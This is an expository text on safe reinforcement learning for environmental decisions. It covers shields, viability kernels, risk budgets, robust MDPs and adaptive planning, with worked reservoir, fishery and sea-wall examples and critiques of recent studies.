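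## Blocking actions that can lead to harm

A shield blocks or replaces dangerous actions before they reach the dam. It has to intervene while the agent can still avoid an overflow. If it blocks only actions that would cause an overflow immediately, it may act too late, when every other action would cause one too.

The states that leave a way out form the safe set, from which some policy can avoid harm for ever. If there are finitely many states, a program can find this set by deletion:

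1. Start with all states in which no harm has occurred.
2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead to harm or to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe set. Every safe state has at least one such action, because step 2 deletes any state without one.

### A reservoir with room for three units

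Suppose a reservoir holds up to 3 units of water. Each week the operator releases 0 or 1 unit, and then 0 or 2 units flow in. There are never two wet weeks in a row, so the state has to include both the water level and whether last week was wet.

At level 3 before a possible wet week, holding could raise the water to 5 units and releasing could raise it to 4. Neither fits, so the first round deletes this state, even though nothing has overflowed and the week may well be dry. It keeps every other state. At level 2 before a possible wet week, releasing leaves 1 unit, and a wet week then raises the level to exactly 3. At level 3 after a wet week, the coming week is certain to be dry, so the operator can release water and bring the level down to 2. The next round deletes no more states.

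| Level | Allowed before a possible wet week | Allowed after a wet week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold | Hold |
| 1 | Hold or release | Hold or release |
| 2 | Release only | Hold or release |
| 3 | Already lost | Release only |

The shield blocks holding at level 2 before a possible wet week because the reservoir could overflow immediately. It also blocks holding at level 3 after a wet week. Holding then cannot cause an overflow in the same week, but it leaves the reservoir full before a week that may be wet. A filter that checked only one week ahead would allow it.

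The result depends heavily on the rule about wet weeks. If any week could be wet, the first round would delete level 3, and the second would delete level 2, because even a release from there could lead to level 3. The third round would delete levels 1 and 0, leaving no safe state, because a run of wet weeks brings in more water than the operator can release.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library with two ways to connect a shield to a learning agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one. Post-shields work with any learning method, but they can distort what the agent learns. For example, if the agent chooses to hold at level 2 and the shield substitutes a release, the agent may attribute the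 result to holding.

### Viability kernels in fisheries and Earth-system models

Environmental modellers studied the same set, which they called the viability kernel, well before anyone applied shields to reinforcement learning. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out viability theory in a 1991 book. In 2001, Christophe Béné, Luc Doyen and Daniel Gabay used it to analyse a fishery with biological and economic limits.

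An invented fishery shows why the combination matters. The fish stock must never fall below 200 tonnes, and the fleet must catch at least 50 tonnes a year to stay in business. The fish left after the catch grow by 20%, so a stock of x becomes

x′ = 1.2(x − catch)

With the smallest permitted catch, a stock of 300 tonnes stays at 300, and any smaller stock shrinks faster every year. The first round of deletion removes stocks below about 217 tonnes, which would fall below the 200-tonne limit within a year. The second removes those below 231, the third those below 242, and further rounds move the boundary closer to 300. A stock of 290 tonnes therefore can't be kept above the limit, although it would take 13 years to fall below it.

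The boundary also depends on what the managers can do. If they could close the fishery and compensate the fleet, a stock of 200 tonnes would grow to 240 in a year, and every stock of 200 tonnes or more would be safe.

In the AYS model, the viability kernel includes the backwaters, where Strnad and colleagues' agents could stay within the limits only by intervening forever. A shield based on this kernel would let an agent enter the backwaters. To keep the agent out, the definition of harm must also include losing access to the green future.

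The computation needed to find the kernel grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 steps per variable has a million cells for the three variables of AYS, but 10¹⁴ for a model with seven. A coarser grid reduces the computation but can misplace the kernel's boundary.

### Allowing a small risk

In most real systems, no action is certain to stay safe forever, so a shield that allows no risk may block almost every action. A less strict shield uses probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the chance of harm if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

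Suppose that a possible wet week in the three-unit reservoir turns out wet with probability 0.1.

| Situation | Risk of releasing | Risk of holding |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 before a possible wet week | 0 | 10% |
| Level 3 after a wet week | 0 | 10% |
| Level 3 before a possible wet week | 10% | 19% |

When the reservoir is at level 3 and the coming week could be wet, releasing water carries a 10% risk, because a wet week would cause an overflow while a dry week would bring the reservoir back to a safe level. A shield with a 10% threshold would allow the release. But it would also allow the agent to hold water at level 2, and to do so again after every dry week, because each risk calculation assumes that the agent will be careful from then on. An agent that never becomes careful has a 65% chance of an overflow within ten weeks (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

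A risk threshold on each action does not limit the total risk of a run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the lowest achievable risk is 10%, but an agent that takes two avoidable risks has a total risk of 27.1%. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold is true of a single action followed by the safest possible behaviour, but not of a whole run.

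The shield experiments used small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In one world, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on icy tiles near lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% produced high rewards early in training, with few falls into the lava. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training. In another world, the agent had to avoid a pursuer, and the shield tolerated no risk and assumed the worst about the pursuer's moves. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to escape.

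### Why a shield cannot allow every safe policy

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues show that the classical shield, which allows no risk, meets both requirements. They prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small environment in which no shield can meet both.

Their proof can be restated as a choice about spring floods. The thaw is equally likely to come early or late. In either case, the operator can release water and avoid any flood, or hold it and accept a 10% chance of one. The overall flood risk must not exceed 5%. Holding water only after an early thaw, or only after a late one, gives an overall risk of 5%, which is within the limit, but holding it in both cases gives 10%.

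Suppose the thaw comes early and the agent chooses to hold. Whether its policy is safe depends on what it would have done after a late thaw, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield allows holding after both early and late thaws, it permits an unsafe policy. If it blocks holding after either one, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as carefully as possible had events gone differently, so it allows holding after either thaw and permits a total risk of 10%. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as recklessly as possible, so it blocks holding in both cases. Saturated shields fall between these two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. One such shield allows holding only after an early thaw and another only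 after a late one, so the designer has to decide in which case to permit the risk.

No known method computes a saturated shield directly, but Heck and colleagues build shields that approach saturation. They start with the classical shield and go through a log of past decisions, adding each decision to the allowed set if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit still meets the risk limit. The order matters because decisions added early use up some of the allowed risk, which may leave too little for more useful decisions later in the log.

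The shield can also grow while the agent is operating, but only between episodes, because changing it during an episode is unsafe. In the spring example, a shield that changed mid-episode would allow holding after an early thaw in some years and after a late thaw in others, and the total risk would rise to 10%.

The shields were tested on grid navigation, drone delivery and power management. The results below are for a delivery drone that ignores safety, with the chance of reaching a bad state limited to 20%. The per-action threshold here applies to an action's extra risk compared with the safest available action.

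| Shield | Chance of a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 20.7% |
| Per-action threshold | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The per-action threshold blocked nothing and failed to keep risk within the limit. The shield built from a log reached the maximum permitted risk and allowed about three times as many actions as the classical one. Its advantage disappeared when the same drone acted at random, probably because the drone's histories rarely repeated, which made the log of little use. There the per-action threshold did better, allowing 84% of actions at a risk of 5.2%.

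Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, so speed would hardly limit the use of shields on a reservoir. All these guarantees assume a fully known MDP, which is a larger obstacle.

### A risk budget

Another solution is to make the agent state in advance how it will use the permitted risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a violation budget, which is the probability of harm still allowed from the current state onwards. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if the expected next budget is no larger than the current one.

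Suppose that the reservoir is at level 2 before a possible wet week and the budget is 10%. If the agent holds, a wet week causes an overflow, and harm that has already happened needs a budget of 100%. The budget b for a dry week must therefore satisfy

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × b ≤ 10%

so b is zero. The agent may hold once, but after a dry week it has to release. The total risk stays at 10% instead of climbing to 65% over ten weeks.

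The budget also resolves the spring example, because an agent with a budget of 5% can assign 10% to an early thaw and nothing to a late one, or the reverse. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which applies to shields that receive only the agent's past and present choices. Here the agent also supplies a plan for what it would do if events went differently.

### Shields built from estimated probabilities

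A shield built for a 10% chance of a wet week gives no guarantee if the true chance is 20%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore estimate an interval for each transition probability from samples. Their shield must keep the chance of harm within the limit for every possible combination of probabilities in those intervals.

If 2 of 20 possible wet weeks were wet, a 95% interval for the chance of a wet week runs from about 1% to 32%. A shield with a 15% limit would then classify level 3 before a possible wet week as too dangerous, even with a release. With 200 wet weeks out of 2,000, or nearly 40 years of records, the interval would narrow to between about 9% and 11%, and the shield would allow the same release.

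More data cannot show that an event is impossible. If none of 200 wet weeks was followed by another wet week, the interval would still include probabilities up to 1.8%, which would leave the three-unit reservoir's zero-risk safe set empty. The method therefore requires knowing either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for every transition that can.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys the shield keeps the chance of harm within the limit, with the same confidence as the intervals. They also prove that the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy, with a gap that shrinks as the intervals narrow. Both results require a finite description of the states that matter for safety. The result about reward also requires that this description keeps different histories separate, because a policy might be safe after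 one history and dangerous after another.

The experiments covered media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman. The researchers used a simulator to sample every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. They compared their robust shields, which used intervals for the estimated probabilities, with a shield that treated the estimates as exact. With few samples, the shield without intervals often missed the safety threshold, even though the agent earned high rewards. The robust shields met the threshold but earned less until they had more data. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

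Each evaluation used 15 episodes, which is few for measuring rare violations. The sampling requirement is a bigger problem for environmental uses. Nobody can test every release thousands of times at every water level of a real dam, so the intervals would describe a simulator instead of the dam.

### Learning to predict failure

When no model is available, an agent can learn a safety critic, a value function that predicts the chance of staying safe. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train one for options, which are short routines such as "hold for three weeks". After each step of a routine, the agent moves its estimate towards

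p × [β + (1 − β) × V(s′)]

where p is the chance that the current step is safe, β is the chance that the routine ends in the next state s′, and V(s′) is the estimated chance of finishing the rest safely. For three weeks of holding at level 2, the estimate settles at 90% for the last week, 81% for the last two and 73% for all three. A check on one week at a time would give 90% and miss the accumulated risk.

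This shield adjusts the probability of each routine instead of blocking unsafe ones. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each routine by the routine's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent can therefore still choose a routine with a poor safety estimate if it strongly prefers that routine. For example, suppose an agent would hold with probability 90% and draw down with probability 10%. If holding is estimated to be 50% safe and drawing down 100% safe, the shielded agent still holds 82% of the time.

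Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two simulated city maps, with ten training runs on each. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians or, on the larger map, entering a military zone. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move by accident. The table shows how much the method reduced violations over all of training, compared with three other methods.

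| Map and comparison method | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large map, learned price on harm | Near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Small map, learned price on harm | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small map, penalty in the reward | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Small map, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The agents with the critic made these gains while still reaching nearly optimal returns on both maps. The one-step shield also had few violations on the large map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal, so the low count there is little evidence of useful safety.

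Training the critic beforehand requires a separate round of data collection, which could be dangerous on a real system. The method also needs some prior knowledge. The researchers supplied correct rules for judging whether the next step was safe and sensors that made no errors, so the agent only had to learn how those one-step risks combine.

### Keeping a way back

A recovery policy offers stronger protection if engineers already have a simple controller that they trust within a limited region. The shield then lets the agent leave that region as long as the controller could bring the system back. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combines this idea with a learned model of how the system moves. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is usually wider where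 there are few data. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the next state if the agent's action goes ahead.
2. It predicts the path that the backup controller would then follow for a fixed number of steps.
3. It allows the action if the whole path, including the margins of error, stays within the safety limits and ends in the trusted region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

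Each check has a small tolerance for error, and the tolerances add up to a limit on the total risk. In a task with 1,000 steps, a tolerance of 0.01% per step limits the total risk to 10%. The designer chooses the tolerances to fit the whole period, which avoids the problem with per-action thresholds. If the period is unlimited, the tolerances must shrink over time so that their sum stays finite.

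Goodall compared the method with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on simulated control tasks. The table gives the average reward in four of these tasks, with the share of safe runs at the end of training in brackets.

| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart at a set speed without dropping a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
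| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield's effect on reward varied widely between tasks. On the cart task, the shielded agent earned less than a fifth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward, while on the hill task it earned the highest reward. The hopping result is less impressive than it looks, because the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The backup controller kept the robot upright and collected the reward for not falling.

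Violations also occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data for their margins of error to be reliable. The guarantee applies only after that point, and it assumes that engineers can supply a backup controller and a region in which it works. For a dam, the controller might be a conservative release rule, but engineers would still have to prove it works in a flood.

### Barrier functions

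Control engineers often describe a safe region with a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. A shield then limits how quickly the system may approach the edge:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s)

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value means more caution. As long as the condition holds at every step, h never becomes negative.

In the invented fishery, the stock must stay at 300 tonnes or more, so h is the stock minus 300. At 500 tonnes, a shield that checks only the safe set allows a catch of up to 250 tonnes, which would reduce the stock to 300 tonnes in one year. With κ = 0.5, h may fall by at most half in a year, so next year's stock must be at least 400 tonnes and the catch can be no more than about 167 tonnes.

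A barrier function replaces a long list of safe states with a formula, which suits systems whose state varies continuously. But the designer must find one that fits the true safe set. A barrier set at the legal limit of 200 tonnes instead of 300 would fail, because at 210 tonnes the condition would require at least 205 tonnes next year, and even the smallest permitted catch would leave only 192. Designers can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier, but its errors near the edge of the safe set become errors in the shield.

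### An action mask for coastal emergencies

Some action filters check preconditions instead of using a safe set. Sano, Casagrande and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels*, trained an agent to respond to storm surges on the Lido di Venezia, the barrier island between Venice and the Adriatic. The agent chooses among actions from the municipal emergency plan, and a mask removes those whose preconditions are not met. For example, the agent can order an assisted evacuation only if resources remain and a passable route leads to a shelter.

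The mask keeps the agent within the plan but does not ensure residents' safety. It always allows "continue monitoring", even if waiting will let the water cut off the last evacuation route. Once the route floods, the mask removes assisted evacuation from the allowed actions. If evacuation was the only way to prevent harm, a shield based on a safe set would have blocked further waiting while the route was still open.

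As a separate safeguard, the simulator takes two mandatory actions whatever the agent chooses. It issues an alert when the one-hour forecast exceeds 110 cm and orders a full evacuation when the forecast reaches 150 cm. The agent learns to use only the five actions that the plan leaves to the duty officer's judgement, such as placing sandbags and opening shelters. Its reward falls as the share of residents in flooded zones rises and, less steeply, with needless evacuations and the cost of crews.

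Sano and colleagues replayed hourly tide records from 1983 to 2024 and tested the agent on 18 24-hour storm periods not used in training. They compared it with the best of 300 simple rules, which was to place sandbags once, when the 12-hour forecast reached 120 cm.

| Decision-maker | Exposure to flooding, person-hours per storm | Needless displacement, person-hours per storm | Storms with no exposure |
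|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory actions only | 2,424 | 40,920 | 39% |
| Plan with its own suggested triggers | 1,439 | 47,269 | 39% |
| Tuned rule | 308 | 41,721 | 72% |
| Learned policy | 262 | 42,007 | 77% |

The learned policy matched the tuned rule but did not clearly beat it. The two had identical outcomes in 16 of the 18 storms, and none of the five training runs met the researchers' preset standard for improvement. With uncertain forecasts and a limit of two sandbag deployments, the rule did slightly better, at 645 person-hours against the policy's 673.

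The simulation left little room for a better strategy because one zone accounted for 90% of the exposure and the simulator, not the agent, determined where the sandbags went. The simulation also omitted MOSE, the movable flood barriers that have protected the lagoon since 2020. All the decision-makers worked under the same preconditions, so the comparison does not show how much the mask contributed.

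## Guarding against a wrong model of the environment

The encodings so far depend on estimated probabilities. In the invented reservoir example, if p is the yearly chance of a flood, holding earns 100 − 500p on average, so it beats drawing down only when p is below 6%.

Suppose the designer believes that p is 5% when it is really 8%. An agent that maximises the mean holds, and earns an average of 60 a year instead of the expected 75. A penalty of 50 per flood doesn't help, because the agent still scores holding at 72.5, which is higher than its score for drawing down. The plan that holds in a fifth of years to meet a 1% flood limit causes floods in 1.6% of years. The CVaR of holding at α = 10% is −300 instead of −150, although here the agent would draw down either way. More training would not correct these errors, because the simulator would keep producing floods at the wrong rate.

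### Planning for the worst model in a set

In a robust MDP, the designer replaces each estimated probability with a set of possible values, called the uncertainty set, and judges a policy by the worst of them. If experts can say only that p lies between 3% and 8%, holding earns between 60 and 85 on average, so the agent judges it by its worst case of 60 and draws down instead. The method suits deep uncertainty because nobody has to say which values in the range are more likely.

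When decisions are linked, the agent works backwards with a worst-case update:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

Here U(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s. For each action, the agent finds the probabilities in this set that give the lowest expected value of the next state. It then picks the action with the highest worst-case value and repeats the update until the values converge. The dual form of CVaR involves a similar calculation, but its set depends on the chosen degree of caution rather than on knowledge of the river. Robust shields apply the same worst-case approach to the chance of harm.

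The worst probabilities can differ between states. For example, a full reservoir is most at risk from a wet year and an empty one from a drought. The update lets a hypothetical adversary choose the probabilities separately for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can combine probabilities that no expert thinks could occur together.

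Suppose the reservoir needs two decisions a year, one in spring and one in autumn, each with the original payoffs. Experts agree that the chance of a flood is 8% in one season and 2% in the other, but disagree about which season is riskier. Holding in both seasons earns 60 + 90 = 150 in either case, while drawing down in both earns 140. The worst-case update assumes 8% in both seasons, so it values holding at 120 and the agent draws down. Linking the two probabilities, so that only one season can have the 8% chance, would solve the problem, but planning with probabilities linked in this way is much harder in general.

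### The cost of a set that is too wide

With a range of 3% to 8%, the robust agent gains 10 a year by drawing down if p is 8%, but loses 5 a year if p is 5% and 15 if p is 3%. If the upper end of the range were 5.5%, the worst case for holding would be 72.5 and the agent would hold. The agent's action therefore depends on the upper end of the range, which someone has to choose.

Flood records offer little help with that choice. If a river flooded twice in 40 years, a 95% interval for p runs from about 0.6% to 17%, and the worst case for holding is about 15. If floods occurred in 5% of years, the operator would need roughly 1,800 years of records for the interval to exclude values above 6%. An operator who relied on flood records alone would in practice always draw down.

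An agent can account for the downside of needless caution by minimising regret, the shortfall compared with the best action for the true probability. For probabilities from 3% to 8%, the largest regret is 10 for holding, at 8%, and 15 for drawing down, at 3%. An agent that minimises the largest regret therefore holds, whereas an agent that maximises the worst return draws down, even though both use the same uncertainty set.

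Constraints can also be robust. To keep floods to at most 1% of years for every p up to 8%, the operator can hold in at most 12.5% of years instead of 20%.

### Averaging, ensembles and updating

A less cautious approach is to average over the possible models. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* describes a version of cost–benefit analysis that gives each climate scenario a probability. If p is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, it averages 5%, and holding earns 75 on average.

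The average estimate of the annual flood probability, p, is enough to calculate one year's mean return, but it understates the risk of repeated floods. The chance of three or more floods in ten years is 1.2% if p is exactly 5%, and 1.6% if p is equally likely to be 3% or 7%. A simulator should therefore use one possible value of p for a whole run instead of using the average every year. Under deep uncertainty, experts also disagree about how likely each value of p is, which is a greater difficulty.

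An ensemble is a set of models fit to different data or built on different assumptions. Suppose five models put the flood chance at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. Holding then earns 74 on average across the ensemble, so an agent that goes by the average will hold. If the agent instead subtracts half the standard deviation of the five results, holding scores 69.7 and the agent draws down. This penalty for disagreement among the models makes the agent more cautious than averaging would, but less cautious than planning for the worst model.

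Agreement within an ensemble is reassuring only if the models do not share the same mistake. Ensembles in environmental management can also be tiny. Chapman and colleagues describe a proposed scheme for horseshoe crab harvests in Delaware Bay, on the US east coast, that includes just two competing models because of limits on computation.

Both approaches can start from today's uncertainty, but observations will reduce it. Suppose p is equally likely to be 3% or 8%. Holding earns 72.5 on average, so the agent holds. If a flood then arrives, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 8% model from 50% to 73%. Holding now earns about 67 on average, so the agent draws down. River gauges record floods whether or not the reservoir is full, so the agent keeps learning. After 11 years without a flood, it returns to holding. The state must therefore include the agent's current belief about p, which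 is another form of state augmentation.

Updating is most valuable when decisions last for decades. For example, a hypothetical town must choose between a low sea wall, which costs 10, and a high one, which costs 30. Planners put the chance of a large rise in sea level by 2050 at 20% and the chance of a small rise at 80%. After a large rise, a low wall would lead to flood damage of 100 unless the town raised the wall in 2050 for another 25.

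| Plan | Expected cost if the chance of a large rise is 20% | Expected cost if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall, never raised | 30 | 70 |
| High wall now | 30 | 30 |
| Low wall, raised if the sea rises a lot | 15 | 25 |

The flexible plan is the cheapest even if the planners are badly wrong about the probability, because the town observes the sea level before it has to spend more. This advantage depends on how much it costs to raise the wall later. If that cost were 60 instead of 25, the flexible plan would cost 46 at a 60% chance of a large rise, and building high at once would be cheaper.

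To estimate the value of waiting, planners need to estimate what they will learn and when. *Perspective on Regional Sea-level Change and Coastal Impacts* describes "learning scenarios", which estimate what people will know at a future date, such as 2050, about sea-level rise after that date.

### A rule for raising dikes

In *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies*, Garner and Keller (2018) applied this kind of updating to a model that the Netherlands uses to help set safety standards for its dikes. In direct policy search, the designer writes a rule with adjustable numbers, simulates it in many possible futures and searches for the numbers that work best. It is closely related to policy optimisation in reinforcement learning and is a forerunner of the sea-wall studies.

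The usual approach is to choose every yearly increase in the dike's height in advance, which takes 300 numbers for a 300-year plan. Garner and Keller's rule needs only ten. Each year it fits a straight line to the previous 30 years of water levels, then uses the slope and the scatter around the line to calculate a buffer and a freeboard. The buffer is the smallest safe distance between the water and the top of the dike. The freeboard is the extra height to add whenever work is necessary, so that the builders don't have to return the next year.

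In the worked example, the water is at 30 cm, the dike is 40 cm high, the buffer is 15 cm and the freeboard is 10 cm. The 10 cm gap between the water and the top of the dike is smaller than the buffer, so the rule raises the dike by 5 cm to restore the buffer and by another 10 cm for freeboard, to a new height of 55 cm.

Each simulated future has its own path for the average sea level:

z = a + bt + ct², plus c*(t − t*) once t exceeds t*

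The last term represents an abrupt acceleration, such as after part of an ice sheet collapses. Garner and Keller generated 100,000 futures with different values for these parameters and for the distribution of storm surges. They kept the cost of building and the expected flood damage as separate objectives because some people care more about one than the other. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects promising solutions, then searched for rules that could not be improved on one objective without doing worse on the other.

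The adaptive rules achieved better combinations of cost and damage than the fixed schedules, and took less computation to find. This strongly supports updating within the model, but it is weaker evidence that updating protects against deep uncertainty, because the futures come from one calibrated probability distribution and damage is averaged over them. The model also assumes that storm surges themselves do not become more severe, although a rule that reacts to scatter in recent water levels could respond if they did.

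### Sea walls for Manhattan

In *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025), Kairui Feng, Ning Lin and colleagues trained an agent to plan coastal defences for Manhattan. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed a series of sea walls called the Big U. The city is building some sections, but the system has no final plan.

Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses* describes how researchers simulated city planners' decisions every ten years until 2100. The planners consider the sea-level rise observed so far and roughly 80,000 scenarios of future rise and the decisions made in response. The score is the cost of the defences plus the estimated flood damage, so spending $10 million and suffering $50 million of damage is worse than spending $30 million and suffering $15 million.

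One comparison method was to build a fixed wall for a historic 100-year flood plus projected sea-level rise, as New York and other coastal cities currently plan. Another was to raise a wall over time according to projections. PreventionWeb's summary of the study describes the conventional methods as static optimisation, dynamic programming and Bayesian approaches.

| Emissions scenario | Reduction in expected cost compared with conventional methods | Further reduction when the agent could use several measures |
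|---|---|---|
| Moderate (SSP2-4.5) | 6–36% | 5% |
| High (SSP5-8.5) | 9–77% | 15% |

The additional measures were retreat and accommodation, such as flood-proofing homes. Planners could combine measures by retreating from the lowest areas, building walls further inland on higher ground and adapting the buildings in between.

The ranges are wide, apparently because the comparison methods differ. If so, the gain over the best conventional method was 6% or 9%, and larger figures such as 77% reflect the weakest method's poor performance. Saving 6% of the cost of defending Manhattan would still be a large sum.

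The learned strategy also did better than conventional methods at limiting unlikely but very costly outcomes, and at avoiding losses when planners had false information about the climate, such as the biased sea-level projection used as an example in a 2024 preprint of the study. The researchers also found that "preparing for the worst" helps more when the strategy is adaptive. A likely reason is that an adaptive planner who starts with a pessimistic forecast can stop raising the wall if the sea rises more slowly than forecast, whereas a planner with a fixed plan keeps spending.

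Robert Kopp, one of the researchers, explains in PreventionWeb's *The most cost-effective approaches to protect against rising seas are flexible, adaptable* that planners who act only once must decide how much weight to give a very high rise in sea level. Too little weight risks enormous damage, and too much leads them to overspend.

All of these results come from simulations. They show that the strategy works well if sea levels, storms, building costs and damage behave as the model assumes, and if planners do what the agent recommends every ten years for most of a century.

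Reviewers of *Optimal Life-Cycle Adaptation of Coastal Infrastructure under Climate Change*, by Gordon Warn and colleagues, raised a further problem with comparisons of this type. The study compared an adaptive policy for coastal defences, found by dynamic programming, with fixed plans. One reviewer objected that real planners revise their plans. In one example, the adaptive policy and the best fixed plan seemed to begin with the same structure, so the fixed plan looked worse only because the calculation assumed that nobody would reconsider it.

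The same reviewer noted that adaptation lowered expected costs by only a few percent. The reviewer suggested this was because storm surges vary so much from year to year that uncertainty about sea level adds little, and because walls of somewhat different heights have similar expected costs. But the model included only future sea levels as new information. Better climate models would also become available, which should make adaptation more valuable.

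The objection about fixed plans applies less to the Manhattan study, because its comparisons included walls that planners raise over time. But the objection does weaken the study's main figures, which include the comparison with a fixed wall.

### Cloudbursts in Copenhagen

In 2011 a cloudburst in Copenhagen caused about 6 billion kroner of damage. Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation*, trained an agent to protect transport in the inner city from such rain between 2024 and 2100. They criticise the Manhattan study for allowing decisions only every ten years and for focusing on wall height. The second criticism overlooks the study's strategies that include accommodation and retreat. Ten-year steps seem reasonable for sea walls, but street drainage offers many smaller choices. In each of 29 zones, the Copenhagen agent can install one of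 seven measures each year, such as a storage tank or a soakaway, which lets water drain into the ground.

The simulator draws one day's rainfall per year from official projections, calculates where the water collects and estimates how it slows or prevents 84,000 trips. The reward is minus the sum of road damage, delays, cancelled trips, construction and maintenance. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the agent's total reward was 22% better than if it had done nothing.

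On smaller versions of the problem, Costa and colleagues compared the agent with Bayesian optimisation, which here searches for a fixed plan. The agent's costs were 0.6–1.7% lower than the fixed plan's over five years with ten zones, and 2.7–3.1% lower over ten years with all 29. These are averages of only three runs, but they fit the reviewer's observation that gains over a good fixed plan can be small.

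The researchers then tested how the agent performs when it is trained for the wrong climate. The table below gives total costs in billions of kroner. The scale printed with the published totals would make them ten times larger, but the separate costs add up to the figures shown here.

| Training scenario | Mild climate (RCP2.6) | Moderate (RCP4.5) | Severe (RCP8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 10.74 | 10.75 | 10.99 |
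| RCP4.5 | 10.74 | 10.77 | 10.95 |
| RCP8.5 | 11.02 | 11.07 | 11.30 |

In Costa and colleagues' study, the agent that trained for the severe climate had the highest costs in all three climates, including the severe one. It spent 3.3 billion kroner on construction, compared with 2.3 billion for the agent that trained for the moderate climate, but the extra 1 billion reduced flood losses by far less than 1 billion. These results are evidence against the study's conclusion that pessimistic training leads to more resilient strategies. However, an agent that trains in a given climate should do at least as well there as agents that trained elsewhere, so this one had probably not found a good policy.

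The other two agents performed almost identically, differing by less than the variation between training runs, so the experiment gives little evidence about which climate assumption is best. It does show that a pessimistic simulator does not guarantee a robust policy, because the agent still has to learn well in it.

The agent also has little chance to discover that its training scenario was wrong. Its state includes the latest flood impacts and the remaining effect of past measures, but no record of how rainfall has changed over several years, whereas Garner and Keller's dike rule uses 30 years of past observations. Costa and colleagues present the same case study in *Learning long term climate-resilient transport adaptation pathways* (2026). They acknowledge that they used three separate scenarios without updating beliefs over time, and they plan to add this.

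### Fisheries with unknown tipping points

Sea wall planners know that higher seas cause more flooding, but fishery managers may not know even the basic form of the stock's dynamics. Suppose a fishery has records only for years when the stock was above 400 tonnes, and two models fit them equally well. The stock recovers from any size in the first model, but in the second it collapses below a tipping point of 250 tonnes, even if fishing stops. An uncertainty set that covers a wide range of growth rates in the first model still leaves out the second, so someone has to think of the tipping point in order to include it.

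Under constant escapement, the standard harvest rule in simple fishery models, the fleet catches all the fish above a fixed stock level each year and stops fishing when the stock is below it. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an agent on a model in which this rule is optimal, without giving the agent the model's equations. Over 100 simulated runs, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the optimal rule.

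The agent set slightly lower quotas than it should have, mostly when the stock was unusually large. Such stocks rarely occurred in the simulations, so the agent had little training on them. The mistake was harmless here, but in a fishery with a tipping point, the rare states could be the small stocks close to collapse, where the quota matters most.

However, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained and tested the agent in the same simulator, which ran exactly the model in question. Their result shows that an agent can do without the equations, but they didn't test whether it can cope when the simulator is wrong.

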